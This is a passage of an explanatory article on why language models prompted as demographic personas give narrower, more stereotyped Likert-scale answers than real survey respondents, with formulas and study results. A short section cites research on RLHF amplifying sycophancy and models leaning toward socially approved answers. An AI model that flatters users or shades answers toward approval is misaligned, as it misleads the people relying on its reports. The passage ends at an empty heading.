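# Typical and narrow answers: how language models fill in rating scales as demographic personas

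## Rating scales, personas and the two response patterns

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Social scientists and market researchers now use such models as stand-ins for survey participants. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, then give it a questionnaire and record its answers as if that person had given them. One questionnaire filled in this way is called a synthetic respondent, and many together make up a synthetic sample, which some researchers call a silicon sample.

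Researchers use language models in place of survey respondents mostly to save time and money. Recruiting a few hundred employees for a workplace study takes weeks or months. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) estimate that 37 models can each fill in a 68-item questionnaire for 100 simulated people in about six hours, for roughly 90 to 160 dollars in total.

Individual answers from a synthetic sample usually look plausible, but comparing a few hundred of them shows that they vary less than real people's answers. This is because they stay close to what is typical for the person described and seldom reach the ends of the scale.

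### Items, scales and persona prompts

A Likert item is a statement or question with a short ordered set of answers. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one from the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire. The item describes the respondent as helpful and unselfish with others, and the answers run from 1 (disagree strongly) through 3 (neither agree nor disagree) to 5 (agree strongly).

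A single item gives an imprecise measurement, because people read words differently and hesitate between neighbouring numbers. Questionnaires therefore combine several items about the same thing into a multi-item scale, and a respondent's score is usually the mean of the answers. The Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, for example, has 17 items in three subscales, which measure vigour, dedication and absorption. Some scales also contain reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. The researcher reverses those answers before averaging, so on a five-point scale an answer of *x* becomes 6 − *x*.

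The text that tells the model whom to answer as is the persona prompt. Most are short lists of demographic facts. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, used seven: country, age, gender, employment status, income, education and marital status. A made-up prompt with one item might read:

> You are a 45-year-old woman. You live in Ohio, work full time as a nurse, have a college degree and are married. Answer the statement below as this person would.
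>
> "I look forward to changes in how my workplace is run."
>
> 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neither agree nor disagree, 4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree
>
> Reply with one number and nothing else.

The last line makes this a direct rating: the model gives a scale number without reasoning or explanation. The rest of the wording varies considerably between studies. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) presented group membership in three ways, as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a short free-text biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be, for instance, a Democrat. The persona prompt in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) describes a survey participant and instructs the model to predict how this person would answer. Taken literally, this is a request for a forecast, and sensible forecasts about strangers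 are seldom extreme.

A study repeats the prompt for every persona. Ideally, each persona copies the profile of one real participant, which gives the researcher one human and one synthetic table, each with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. Most studies fill each cell with a single answer written by the model. Santurkar and colleagues instead recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer option, which gives a whole distribution from a single prompt. The researcher can then compare the two tables at several levels: the average answer to an item, the spread around it, the correlations between items, the differences between groups, or the match between each synthetic respondent and the person behind the profile. The tables may match at one level but not at another.

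### Narrow answers and stereotyped answers

Synthetic answers can fall in too narrow a range, and they can follow the persona too closely. These two patterns are easy to confuse.

Narrowness has two aspects. Central tendency responding means favouring the middle or most typical points of a scale and avoiding its ends. Variance compression means that synthetic answers vary less than those of the people they represent. Central tendency responding usually compresses variance, but compression can also occur at the end of a scale. If every synthetic respondent answers 5, for example, the variance is zero even though nobody has avoided the ends. Garzón and colleagues use "central tendency bias" for answers that drift toward the population average, wherever on the scale that average lies.

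Stereotyped responding means that a persona's attributes predict the model's answers better than the same attributes predict real people's answers. Suppose half the personas are managers, and consider three imaginary models.

- The first answers 5 for every manager and 1 for everyone else. The standard deviation is 2, more than most human samples show, yet job role fixes every answer. This is stereotyping without narrowness.
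- The second answers 3 or 4 at random, whatever the persona. The standard deviation is only 0.5 and job role predicts nothing, so the answers are narrow without being stereotyped.
- The third answers 4 for every manager and 3 for everyone else. Its standard deviation is also 0.5, but role now fixes every answer.

To distinguish the second model from the third, a researcher has to split the variance into a part between personas and a part within them, because no measure of total spread can do this.

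Real models also differ in which of the two patterns they show more strongly. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from participants in the European Social Survey and ran them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. In both models, persona characteristics determined the answers far more than they do in humans. Relative to the human variance, this effect was stronger in Gemini, while GPT-5-mini's answers were more compressed. Suchecki and Florès conclude that the two patterns are distinct properties, which seems right, although two models are a small basis for a ranking.

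### Equal means, unequal spread

Suppose that real employees and synthetic respondents both answer the item about workplace changes, with these results:

| Answer | Real people | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 10% | 0% |
| 2, disagree | 20% | 5% |
| 3, neither | 25% | 70% |
| 4, agree | 30% | 25% |
| 5, strongly agree | 15% | 0% |
| Mean | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.21 | 0.51 |

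The two samples have exactly the same mean, so a validation that compared only averages would pass the synthetic one. But their distributions are very different. A quarter of the real employees chose an endpoint of the scale, while no synthetic respondent did. Among the real employees, 45 percent agree with the statement and 30 percent disagree, so a manager would conclude that the workforce is divided. In the synthetic sample, 25 percent agree and 5 percent disagree, so the manager would conclude that most employees are neutral.

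The favoured answer in this example is the exact middle, which is common, but a synthetic sample may just as well cluster one step above the middle, depending on both the item and the model. A model may settle on 4 for a flattering statement that nearly everyone endorses, where real people divide between 4 and 5, and on 2 for a statement that describes lapses at work. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of value surveys across Europe, singles out Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large for favouring middle answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told their models to use the full scale after several had defaulted to 3 in pilot runs. A low share of 3s is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the scale as people do, and empty endpoints are a more dependable sign that it does not.

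### Measures of spread, response style and coherence

**Mean and standard deviation.** If a share $p_k$ of respondents gives the answer $k$, the mean is $\mu=\sum_k k\,p_k$ and the standard deviation (SD) is $\sqrt{\sum_k p_k (k-\mu)^2}$. Researchers often report the synthetic SD divided by the human one, which in the example is 0.42. The ratio of variances is the square of this, about 0.18, so the same shortfall looks much worse when a study reports variances. The SD can be calculated across respondents for a single item, or across items for a single respondent, and a model's answers can have too little spread in either case.

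**Endpoint and midpoint shares** are the percentages of answers at the two ends and at the centre of the scale. In the example, the endpoint share falls from 25 percent for the real employees to zero for the synthetic ones, and the midpoint share rises from 25 to 70 percent. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses a finer measure called extremeness, which is the average distance of the answers from the midpoint after the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. Extremeness is 0.25 for the real employees and 0.075 for the synthetic ones. The same study also scores an artificial respondent that always picks the midpoint. Although this respondent has no opinions, groups whose members answer moderately score as more similar to it than groups who use the ends of the scale. A model can therefore seem close to a social group just because both use the scale in the same way.

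**Acquiescence** is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick that puts the effect in people at around 10 percent. Measuring it requires a balanced scale, which has items keyed in both directions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1, leave the reverse-keyed items unflipped, average each kind of item separately and then average the two results. Someone who welcomes change gives 5 to the forward items and 1 to the reversed ones, which yields (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Someone who dislikes change gives the opposite answers and also gets 0.5. A respondent who answers 4 to everything gets 0.75. The averaging cancels out opinion and leaves only net agreement. A respondent who always answers 3 also scores 0.5, so the index cannot detect central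 tendency responding. A model that overlooks the "not" in a reversed item will agree with both wordings and look acquiescent, even though it has misread the question.

**Cronbach's alpha.** Alpha measures how strongly the items of a scale move together across respondents. For a scale of $k$ items,

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{v_{\text{total}}-(v_1+v_2+\dots+v_k)}{v_{\text{total}}},$$

where $v_1$ to $v_k$ are the variances of the single items and $v_{\text{total}}$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the larger the variance of the total becomes. Take three items with a variance of 1 each. If every pair correlates at 0.5, then $v_{\text{total}}=6$ and alpha is 0.75. At correlations of 0.8 it is 0.92.

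In ordinary survey work, a high alpha is a good sign. In a synthetic sample, it may only mean that the model applied one attitude to all of a persona's answers, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė score a model by how far its alpha is from the human one, whether above or below. Alpha does not measure spread. If every answer moves halfway toward its item's mean, all the variances fall to a quarter of their original values, which leaves the fraction in the formula, and therefore alpha, unchanged.

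**Total variation distance.** This compares two whole distributions, $p$ and $q$, over the same answers:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the example, the five differences are 10, 15, 45, 5 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 90. The distance is half of that, 0.45, meaning that 45 percent of the respondents in one sample would have to change their answer to match the other. *Sample What You Say* (2026) applies the measure to a related problem, how far a model's random draws stray from a distribution given in the prompt.

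Total variation ignores the order of the answers, a drawback that Santurkar and colleagues point out. If all humans answer "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is exactly as far from them as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale each answer has to move. For the synthetic sample in the example, the average move is 0.7 of a step. They divide this distance by the longest possible move, here four steps, and subtract the result from 1, which would give the sample an agreement score of 0.825. That score looks respectable even though nobody in the sample holds a strong view, and such scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison.

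### Early claims and early doubts

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) did much to popularize the method in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that a language model has many biases, one for each kind of person whose writing it was trained on, and that the right prompt can select among them. Earlier discussion had treated a model's bias as a single slant. Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely a model reproduces the attitudes of different human groups and the relations between those attitudes.

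Their procedure, silicon sampling, also deals with an obvious objection, that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. The researcher takes the personas from a representative survey and leaves only the answers to the model:

$$P(V)=\sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V\mid B)\;P_{\text{survey}}(B),$$

where $B$ is a backstory and $V$ a vote. The correction works only if the model gets the first factor right, the full distribution of votes among people who share a backstory.

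Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with first-person backstories from the American National Election Studies. In the simulated votes for 2012, Mitt Romney received 39.1 percent of the two-party vote, against 40.4 percent among the survey's respondents. Across respondents, simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. Independents were the exception, with correlations of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02.

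These results are impressive, but they do not test narrowness. A two-party vote has no middle option. The backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict an American's vote, and for the correlations the researchers converted each predicted probability into a vote using a 0.5 cutoff. A best guess and a realistic spread of answers differ most for independents, whose profile leaves the vote open. Argyle and colleagues expected the distributions to match and did not claim to reproduce individuals.

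Santurkar and colleagues directly compared the distributions of answers from people and models. They used Pew Research polls to build OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the answers of 60 US demographic groups, and put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. The most extreme case was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, which typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. Santurkar and colleagues then sharpened the human distributions until each group's most common answer dominated. The model's answers resembled the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates, which means it reproduced the typical opinion of those groups without the disagreement within them.

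On 500 contentious questions, persona prompts moved most models only a little closer to the group named in the prompt, and none of the gaps between well and poorly represented groups closed. The improvement was small even though the researchers used each model's best result from three prompt forms on every question.

Later work has questioned whether demographic personas help at all. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) compared answers from two open-weight chat models with US answers to the World Values Survey, across more than 70,000 respondent-item pairs. Adding the persona did not clearly improve the match overall and in many cases made it worse, with the largest distortions in a small set of questions and in underrepresented groups.

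## Theory: why a best guess about a profile varies less than people do

People who share a demographic profile still disagree. One 45-year-old nurse from Ohio may welcome a reorganization while another dreads it, and a persona prompt that contains only their profile leaves out whatever makes them differ. A model can either draw at random from the answers such people might give or give its best guess. If it always gives its best guess, its answers lose the variation among people with the same profile. The law of total variance shows how much of the total variance this is.

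### The law of total variance

Let $Y$ be a person's answer to an item and $X$ the profile in the persona prompt. The average answer of all real people who share a profile, $E[Y\mid X]$, is called the conditional mean. The law of total variance splits the spread of the answers into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X])+E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)].$$

The total variance is the variance of the profile averages (the between-persona variance) plus the average variance among people with the same profile (the within-persona variance). Within-persona variance comes partly from lasting differences that no list of demographics records and partly from momentary ones, since the same person might answer differently next week. Suchecki and Florès cite a 1992 model by John Zaller and Stanley Feldman in which a survey answer is an average over whatever considerations come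 to mind at that moment.

A respondent who always gives the conditional mean has no within-persona variance at all. Suppose a company has two equally large groups of employees, whose true mean answers to an item are 2.8 and 3.2, with an SD of 1.1 inside each group. The group means lie 0.2 on either side of the overall mean, so the between-persona variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The within-persona variance is 1.1² = 1.21. Together they make 1.25, an SD of 1.12, and group membership accounts for only 3 percent of the variance. Three imaginary models might answer for these employees as follows:

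| Respondents | First group | Second group | Between-persona variance | Within-persona variance | Total SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real employees | mean 2.8 | mean 3.2 | 0.04 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Model giving the group mean | always 2.8 | always 3.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The same, rounded to a scale point | always 3 | always 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model exaggerating the difference | always 2 | always 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

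The model that answers with the group mean is correct on average for both groups, but its SD is less than 20 percent of the human SD. Rounding removes the remaining variation, because a Likert item has no answer between 2 and 3. The exaggerating model has nearly the human SD, but all of its variance comes from stereotyping, which widens the gap between the groups from 0.4 to 2.

### Guessing from scarce information

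Any predictor that has to name one answer per profile will give narrow answers, whether it is a language model, a regression or a personnel manager. If the predictor names $g$, its expected squared error for a person with that profile is

$$E[(Y-g)^2\mid X]=\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)+(E[Y\mid X]-g)^2,$$

which is smallest when $g$ is the conditional mean. A random draw from the answers of people with the same profile would have the right spread but twice the error, because the draw and the real person both scatter around the mean. In the example the expected error is 1.21 for the group mean and 2.42 for a draw. A researcher who selects models or prompts by their error on individuals will therefore tend to select narrow ones.

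Statisticians have long known this problem from filling gaps in a table with predictions from the other columns. In *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of his textbook on missing data, Stef van Buuren predicts missing ozone readings from solar radiation. The filled-in values vary less than the measured ones, and the correlation between ozone and radiation rises from 0.35 to 0.39, even though only 24 percent of the readings were missing. Adding random noise of the right size to each prediction corrects this, though it makes the individual predictions less accurate. A synthetic sample is a more extreme case because the model fills in the entire column.

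This account also predicts how narrow the answers should be. If the profile explains a share $R^2$ of the human variance, a perfect guesser's SD is $\sqrt{R^2}$ times the human SD. The personas of Suchecki and Florès had 31 attributes and explained about 19 percent of the human variance, so a perfect guesser's SD would be 0.44 times the human SD. In a subsample of 1,000 personas, GPT-5-mini's variance was 61 percent of the human variance, an SD ratio of about 0.78. The model's answers therefore varied less than people's but much more than a perfect guesser's would. Something besides caution must be adding spread, and the obvious candidate is that the model exaggerates differences between personas.

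Suchecki and Florès also tested directly whether the models' answers lie near the conditional mean, which they estimated by regression. The average squared distance from it, in units of human variance, was 0.81 for real people, 0.83 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-5-mini. Both models, however, answered too high or too low on average for many items. With those shifts removed, the distance fell to 0.59 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-5-mini. On obedience and loyalty toward leaders, both models remained farther from the conditional mean than people were. The models' answers therefore resemble best guesses, but rather poor ones, since a perfect guesser's distance would be zero.

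Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put the same idea in Bayesian terms. The model's answers without a persona serve as a prior, the personal data update it, and the result stays "shrunk" toward the prior. They studied digital twins, synthetic respondents each built from detailed data about one real person, here answers to over 500 earlier questions. The twins' SD was lower than the humans' for 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins also answered more like the model without a persona (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than like their human counterparts (0.252). Peng and colleagues read this as too little adjustment to the person, but a perfect guesser would show the same ordering. In the two-group example, the correct group means lie 0.2 from the overall mean but, if answers are roughly bell-shaped, typically about 0.9 from an individual employee's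 answer.

If the answers are best guesses, they should vary more when the personas include more informative details. Best guesses differ only between personas, and each detail turns some of the variation among people who share a persona into variation between personas. If a model instead drew at random from the correct distribution for each persona, the total spread would be the same however short the personas were. Consistent with the best-guess account, the average share of the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 percent when Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential attributes from GPT-5-mini.

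### Rewards for the most common answer

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, blame what models learn to optimize. The title borrows Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" of conventional opinion. Their "accuracy-optimization hypothesis" holds that training rewards a model for matching the user's opinion, and that the best strategy for matching an unknown person is always to give the most common one. Suppose a share $p_i$ of a group holds opinion $i$, with $p_1$ the largest share, and the model voices opinion $i$ with probability $q_i$. The chance of a match is

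$$U=\sum_i p_i q_i\;\le\;p_1\sum_i q_i=p_1,$$

and the model reaches this maximum by setting $q_1=1$. For the item about workplace changes, always answering 4 matches 30 percent of the real employees, while drawing answers in the human proportions matches only 22.5 percent.

Li and colleagues contrast this with a "biased sample hypothesis", that the training text overrepresents some opinions. Biased text could explain why a model favours the wrong answer, but not why it gives that answer almost every time. They put two questions from a 2020 US election survey, on abortion and immigration, to GPT-4 and three Llama models under 395 demographic profiles. On abortion, GPT-4 put more than 95 percent of its probability on one answer for 80 percent of the profiles. Only 40 percent of the human groups were that uniform, and this figure is inflated because only about 6,500 respondents were split among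 the 395 groups, and a group with one respondent is automatically uniform.

However, GPT-4 was not especially accurate. Its average match rate was 0.55, while always giving each group's true most common answer would have produced 0.77. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' account, since a model can only give the answer that looks most common from its training text. But the result is much clearer evidence that GPT-4 concentrates its answers than that it optimizes them for accuracy.

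The hypothesis has a bigger problem with the first stage of training, next-word prediction, to which Li and colleagues partly attribute the effect. A base model, one trained only to predict text, is trained to minimize the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$, rather than to maximize matches. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities, $q$, equal the true ones, $p$. Suppose a model puts 96 percent on answer 4 and 1 percent on each of the others. It matches 29.5 percent of the people in the example, more than a faithful sampler would, but its cross-entropy is 3.24 against the sampler's 1.54, because the logarithm adds a large penalty when a model treats a common answer as nearly impossible. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) expresses the same property in terms of rewards. Cross-entropy training acts like a reward for each correct word, divided by the probability the model had given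 it, so the reward is larger for unexpected words.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from people's. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. The difference between this chance for the model and for people is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value. A model that has learned the human distribution well enough therefore cannot be much too narrow. With limited data, its answers may vary too little or too much.

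Accuracy optimization more plausibly describes post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and developers reward the good ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a simple setting that maximizing expected reward drives the probabilities of different outcomes apart until only a few outcomes remain, even if learning works perfectly. This happens because each reward counts in proportion to how often the model already produces that outcome. The proposed remedy is to divide the reward by that probability, as cross-entropy already does. But developers seldom reward assistants for answering surveys as a persona, so the habit of favoring a few answers would have to carry over from questions that have one right answer.

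### Typical text and sharpened distributions

Human raters may also cause the narrowing. Developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer, fit a reward function to these choices and train the model to score well on it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias: they prefer familiar, predictable text, even when a more unusual response is just as good. They write the learned reward for a response $y$ as

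$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

leaving aside a noise term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

Post-training then looks for a distribution $\pi$ with a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

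$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This is largest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to the denominator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the reward gives a factor $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, and therefore

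$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

When several responses are equally good, the quality factor cancels. What remains is the base model's distribution raised to a power above 1, which makes likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose the base model reproduces the human answers about workplace changes perfectly and $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing each share and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent gives:

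| Answer | Human and base model | After sharpening with power 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 25% | 28% |
| 4 | 30% | 49% |
| 5 | 15% | 6% |
| Standard deviation | 1.21 | 0.88 |

The endpoints fall from 25 to 8 percent of the answers because they were less common to begin with. The derivation doesn't refer to endpoints. On a polarized item with 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40 percent, raising the shares to the same power would put 49 percent at each end and increase the SD from 1.84 to 1.99. Typicality bias therefore predicts fewer distinct answers, but it predicts less variance only where people's answers cluster around one peak. By contrast, a model that guessed the mean would answer 3 to the polarized item every time.

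*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated assistant responses. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, raters found the more typical text more helpful, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that the bias exists in ratings of prose. Applying it to scale numbers requires assuming that a preference for familiar sentences also makes a model favour a 4 over a 5. The estimate also does not determine $\gamma$, because the developer chooses $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 0.57, $\gamma$ is 3 only when $\beta$ is about 0.29.

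### Models that cannot draw at random

A model might have a good idea of how opinions are distributed and still be unable to pick from them at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this without personas or opinions. When they asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 78 percent of the time. When they told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time, and when they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. The model evidently took the probabilities into account, but it didn't randomize its answers.

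Another of their targets put half the probability on 1 and half on 5, but GPT-4o always answered 1. A model that fails to draw at random therefore gives narrow answers, but not necessarily moderate ones.

Researchers can usually raise a model's temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the words it chooses from. In some cases, though, the model favoured one option so heavily that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2. Jang and colleagues found that base models sample better, though not reliably. If this strong preference for one option is the main cause of narrow survey answers, a synthetic respondent will repeat its answer when asked again, and nearly all the variance will be between personas.

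### Approved answers and avoided endpoints

Models may also lean toward socially approved answers. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers correlated less with people's on outcomes where social desirability was prominent, and their descriptive results suggest that the twins gave more approved answers. This lean may come from rater preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how a systematic bias among raters carries over into the learned reward, but it deals with agreement with the user, so applying it to approved survey answers is an analogy.

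A pull toward approval mainly shifts the mean, and narrows the answers only when they pile up at one end. If everyone below 5 in the workplace example moved up one step, the mean would rise from 3.2 to 4.05 and the SD would fall from 1.21 to 1.02. The share answering 5 would triple, to 45 percent. On an item about cutting corners at work, the same pull should lead to many 1s.

Reluctance to use extreme categories has the opposite effect on the endpoints. If everyone who would have answered 1 or 5 moved one step inward, the mean would hardly change, at 3.15, while the SD would fall to 0.85. This reluctance should depend little on the item's wording or the persona, so even a zealot would answer 2 or 4. This account is the closest to what survey researchers call a response style, but it describes the pattern more than it explains it. A researcher can test it by adding categories beyond the ends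 of the scale. A model that merely avoids the outermost labels should then start using the old endpoints.

### Predictions of the six accounts

Several of these causes may operate together, and some feed into others. A model that guesses from scarce information and also cannot draw at random will give narrow answers for both reasons. Under most of the accounts, asking the model to describe the distribution of answers instead of giving a single answer should restore the spread, so success with that method is little help in deciding which account is right. Results from base models are more informative, because under three of the accounts most of the narrowing happens in post-training. The entries below show what each account implies if its cause acts alone.

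| Account | Does a base model show it? | Does it vanish when the model describes a distribution? | Does more persona detail help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from scarce information | Yes, if it gives best guesses | Yes | Yes, if the details predict the answer |
| Accuracy optimization | Little, if rewards in post-training are the cause | Yes | Only where it changes the most common answer |
| Typicality bias | No | Mostly | Partly; the sharpening remains |
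| Inability to draw at random | Less | Yes | Between personas, not within them |
| Pull toward approved answers | Less, if raters are the cause | No, the description should lean the same way | Little |
| Reluctance to use extreme categories | Unclear | Yes, if it affects only the choice of an answer | No |

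## Comparisons with real respondents in attitude surveys

Surveys that record people's attributes along with their answers can be used to test synthetic respondents directly. In a matched design, the researcher builds each synthetic respondent from the attributes of one real participant, asks the model the same questions, and compares its answers with the participant's.

When each synthetic respondent is based on a real one, both sets of answers represent the same mix of people, so differences between the sets cannot be due to who took part. The researcher can measure how much the answers in each set vary, how much of that variation is related to the attributes in the persona, and whether synthetic respondents based on trusting people also give more trusting answers.

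A matched comparison cannot show why a model's answers are narrow. A model that answers "somewhat worried" for nearly every persona may be guessing from too little information, or it may be unable to choose answers at random, and both would produce the same answers. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the persona, the form of the question or the model's training. The human answers are also a noisy benchmark, since many participants would answer differently if asked again a month later.

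### Variation that follows the persona

Suchecki and Florès drew their 14,000 European Social Survey participants in equal numbers from 28 countries. Each persona listed the participant's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and their answers to 21 items on personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. The 15 test questions covered trust, politics, immigration, redistribution, authority, climate, religion and life satisfaction. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each question in a separate call, so neither model had access to its earlier answers for the same persona.

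They then predicted the answers from the 31 attributes with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small to avoid overfitting. They ran the same regression on the human, Gemini and GPT-5-mini answers, and always tested it on respondents that they had left out of the fit. The regression gives $R^2$, the share of each source's variance that the persona explains. To compare sources that differ in spread, they converted this share into units of human variance:

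$$\text{persona part}=R^2\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{synthetic answers})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human answers})}.$$

Averaged over the 15 questions, the results were:

| | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona part, in human variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remainder, in human variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Persona's share of the source's own variance | 19% | 70% | 73% |

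The persona accounts for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The remaining variation is about a third of the human value in Gemini and less than a fifth in GPT-5-mini.

Stereotyping and compression need separate measures because they can offset each other in the total variance. Gemini's total variance is 87 percent of the human value because exaggerated differences between personas make up for most of the missing variation among people with the same profile. A researcher who checked only the total would conclude that Gemini is nearly right. If Gemini had kept its persona differences and also matched the human variation within profiles, its total variance would be 1.43 times the human value.

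Gemini ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most likely word every time, so repeating a prompt should give nearly the same answer. Most of the variation in Gemini's answers that the linear regression missed must therefore also come from the persona. A more flexible regression raised the explained share from 70 to 74 percent. GPT-5-mini ran at a fixed temperature of 1, which should have widened its answers, but they were narrower than Gemini's.

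Measurement error in surveys is unlikely to explain why personas predict human answers less well than GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès calculated that if 30 percent of the variance in human answers were noise, the persona would explain 27 percent of the rest, compared with 88 percent for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction for its run-to-run variation. The gap on a typical question would close only if more than three quarters of the human variance were noise, which is hard to believe of an established survey.

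### Narrow on one question and wide on the next

The averages hide large differences between questions. All figures below are in units of the human variance for the same question.

| Question | Persona part, humans | Gemini, total | Gemini, persona part | GPT-5-mini, total | GPT-5-mini, persona part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | 0.23 | 1.57 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
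| Most people can be trusted | 0.17 | 1.83 | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Country needs loyalty to its leaders | 0.16 | 1.29 | 0.72 | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Interest in politics | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

On obedience, differences in persona alone make the models' answers vary more than real people's answers vary for all reasons combined. Gemini's answers vary more than people's on six of the 15 questions and GPT-5-mini's do on two, so although the models' answers tend to vary less than people's (variance compression), there are clear exceptions.

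The persona's wording explains many of these exceptions. It includes how important the participant finds "doing what is told and following rules", which closely resembles a question about obedience. This item accounts for 67 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers on obedience and 39 percent in Gemini's, but 10 percent in people's. Caring for nature has a similarly outsized influence on answers about personal responsibility for climate change. Among real people, country of residence is the best predictor on most of the 15 questions. It accounts for 32 percent of the predictable variation in their answers on average, compared with 14 percent for Gemini and 9 percent for GPT-5-mini.

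The prompt may explain part of this. All 21 value items came directly before the question, Suchecki and Florès never varied the order, and the prompts were in English for all 28 countries. But the models do depend on these items. In a separate experiment, withholding the three most influential attributes removed about half of the persona part of GPT-5-mini's answers.

Interest in politics shows the opposite pattern. The personas include nothing similar to this question, and both models gave the same answer for most of them. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89 percent of the personas and Gemini for 80 percent, compared with 33 percent of the real participants. A fifth of the participants were not at all interested, an answer the models gave for about one persona in a thousand.

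### More typical than people, but not accurate

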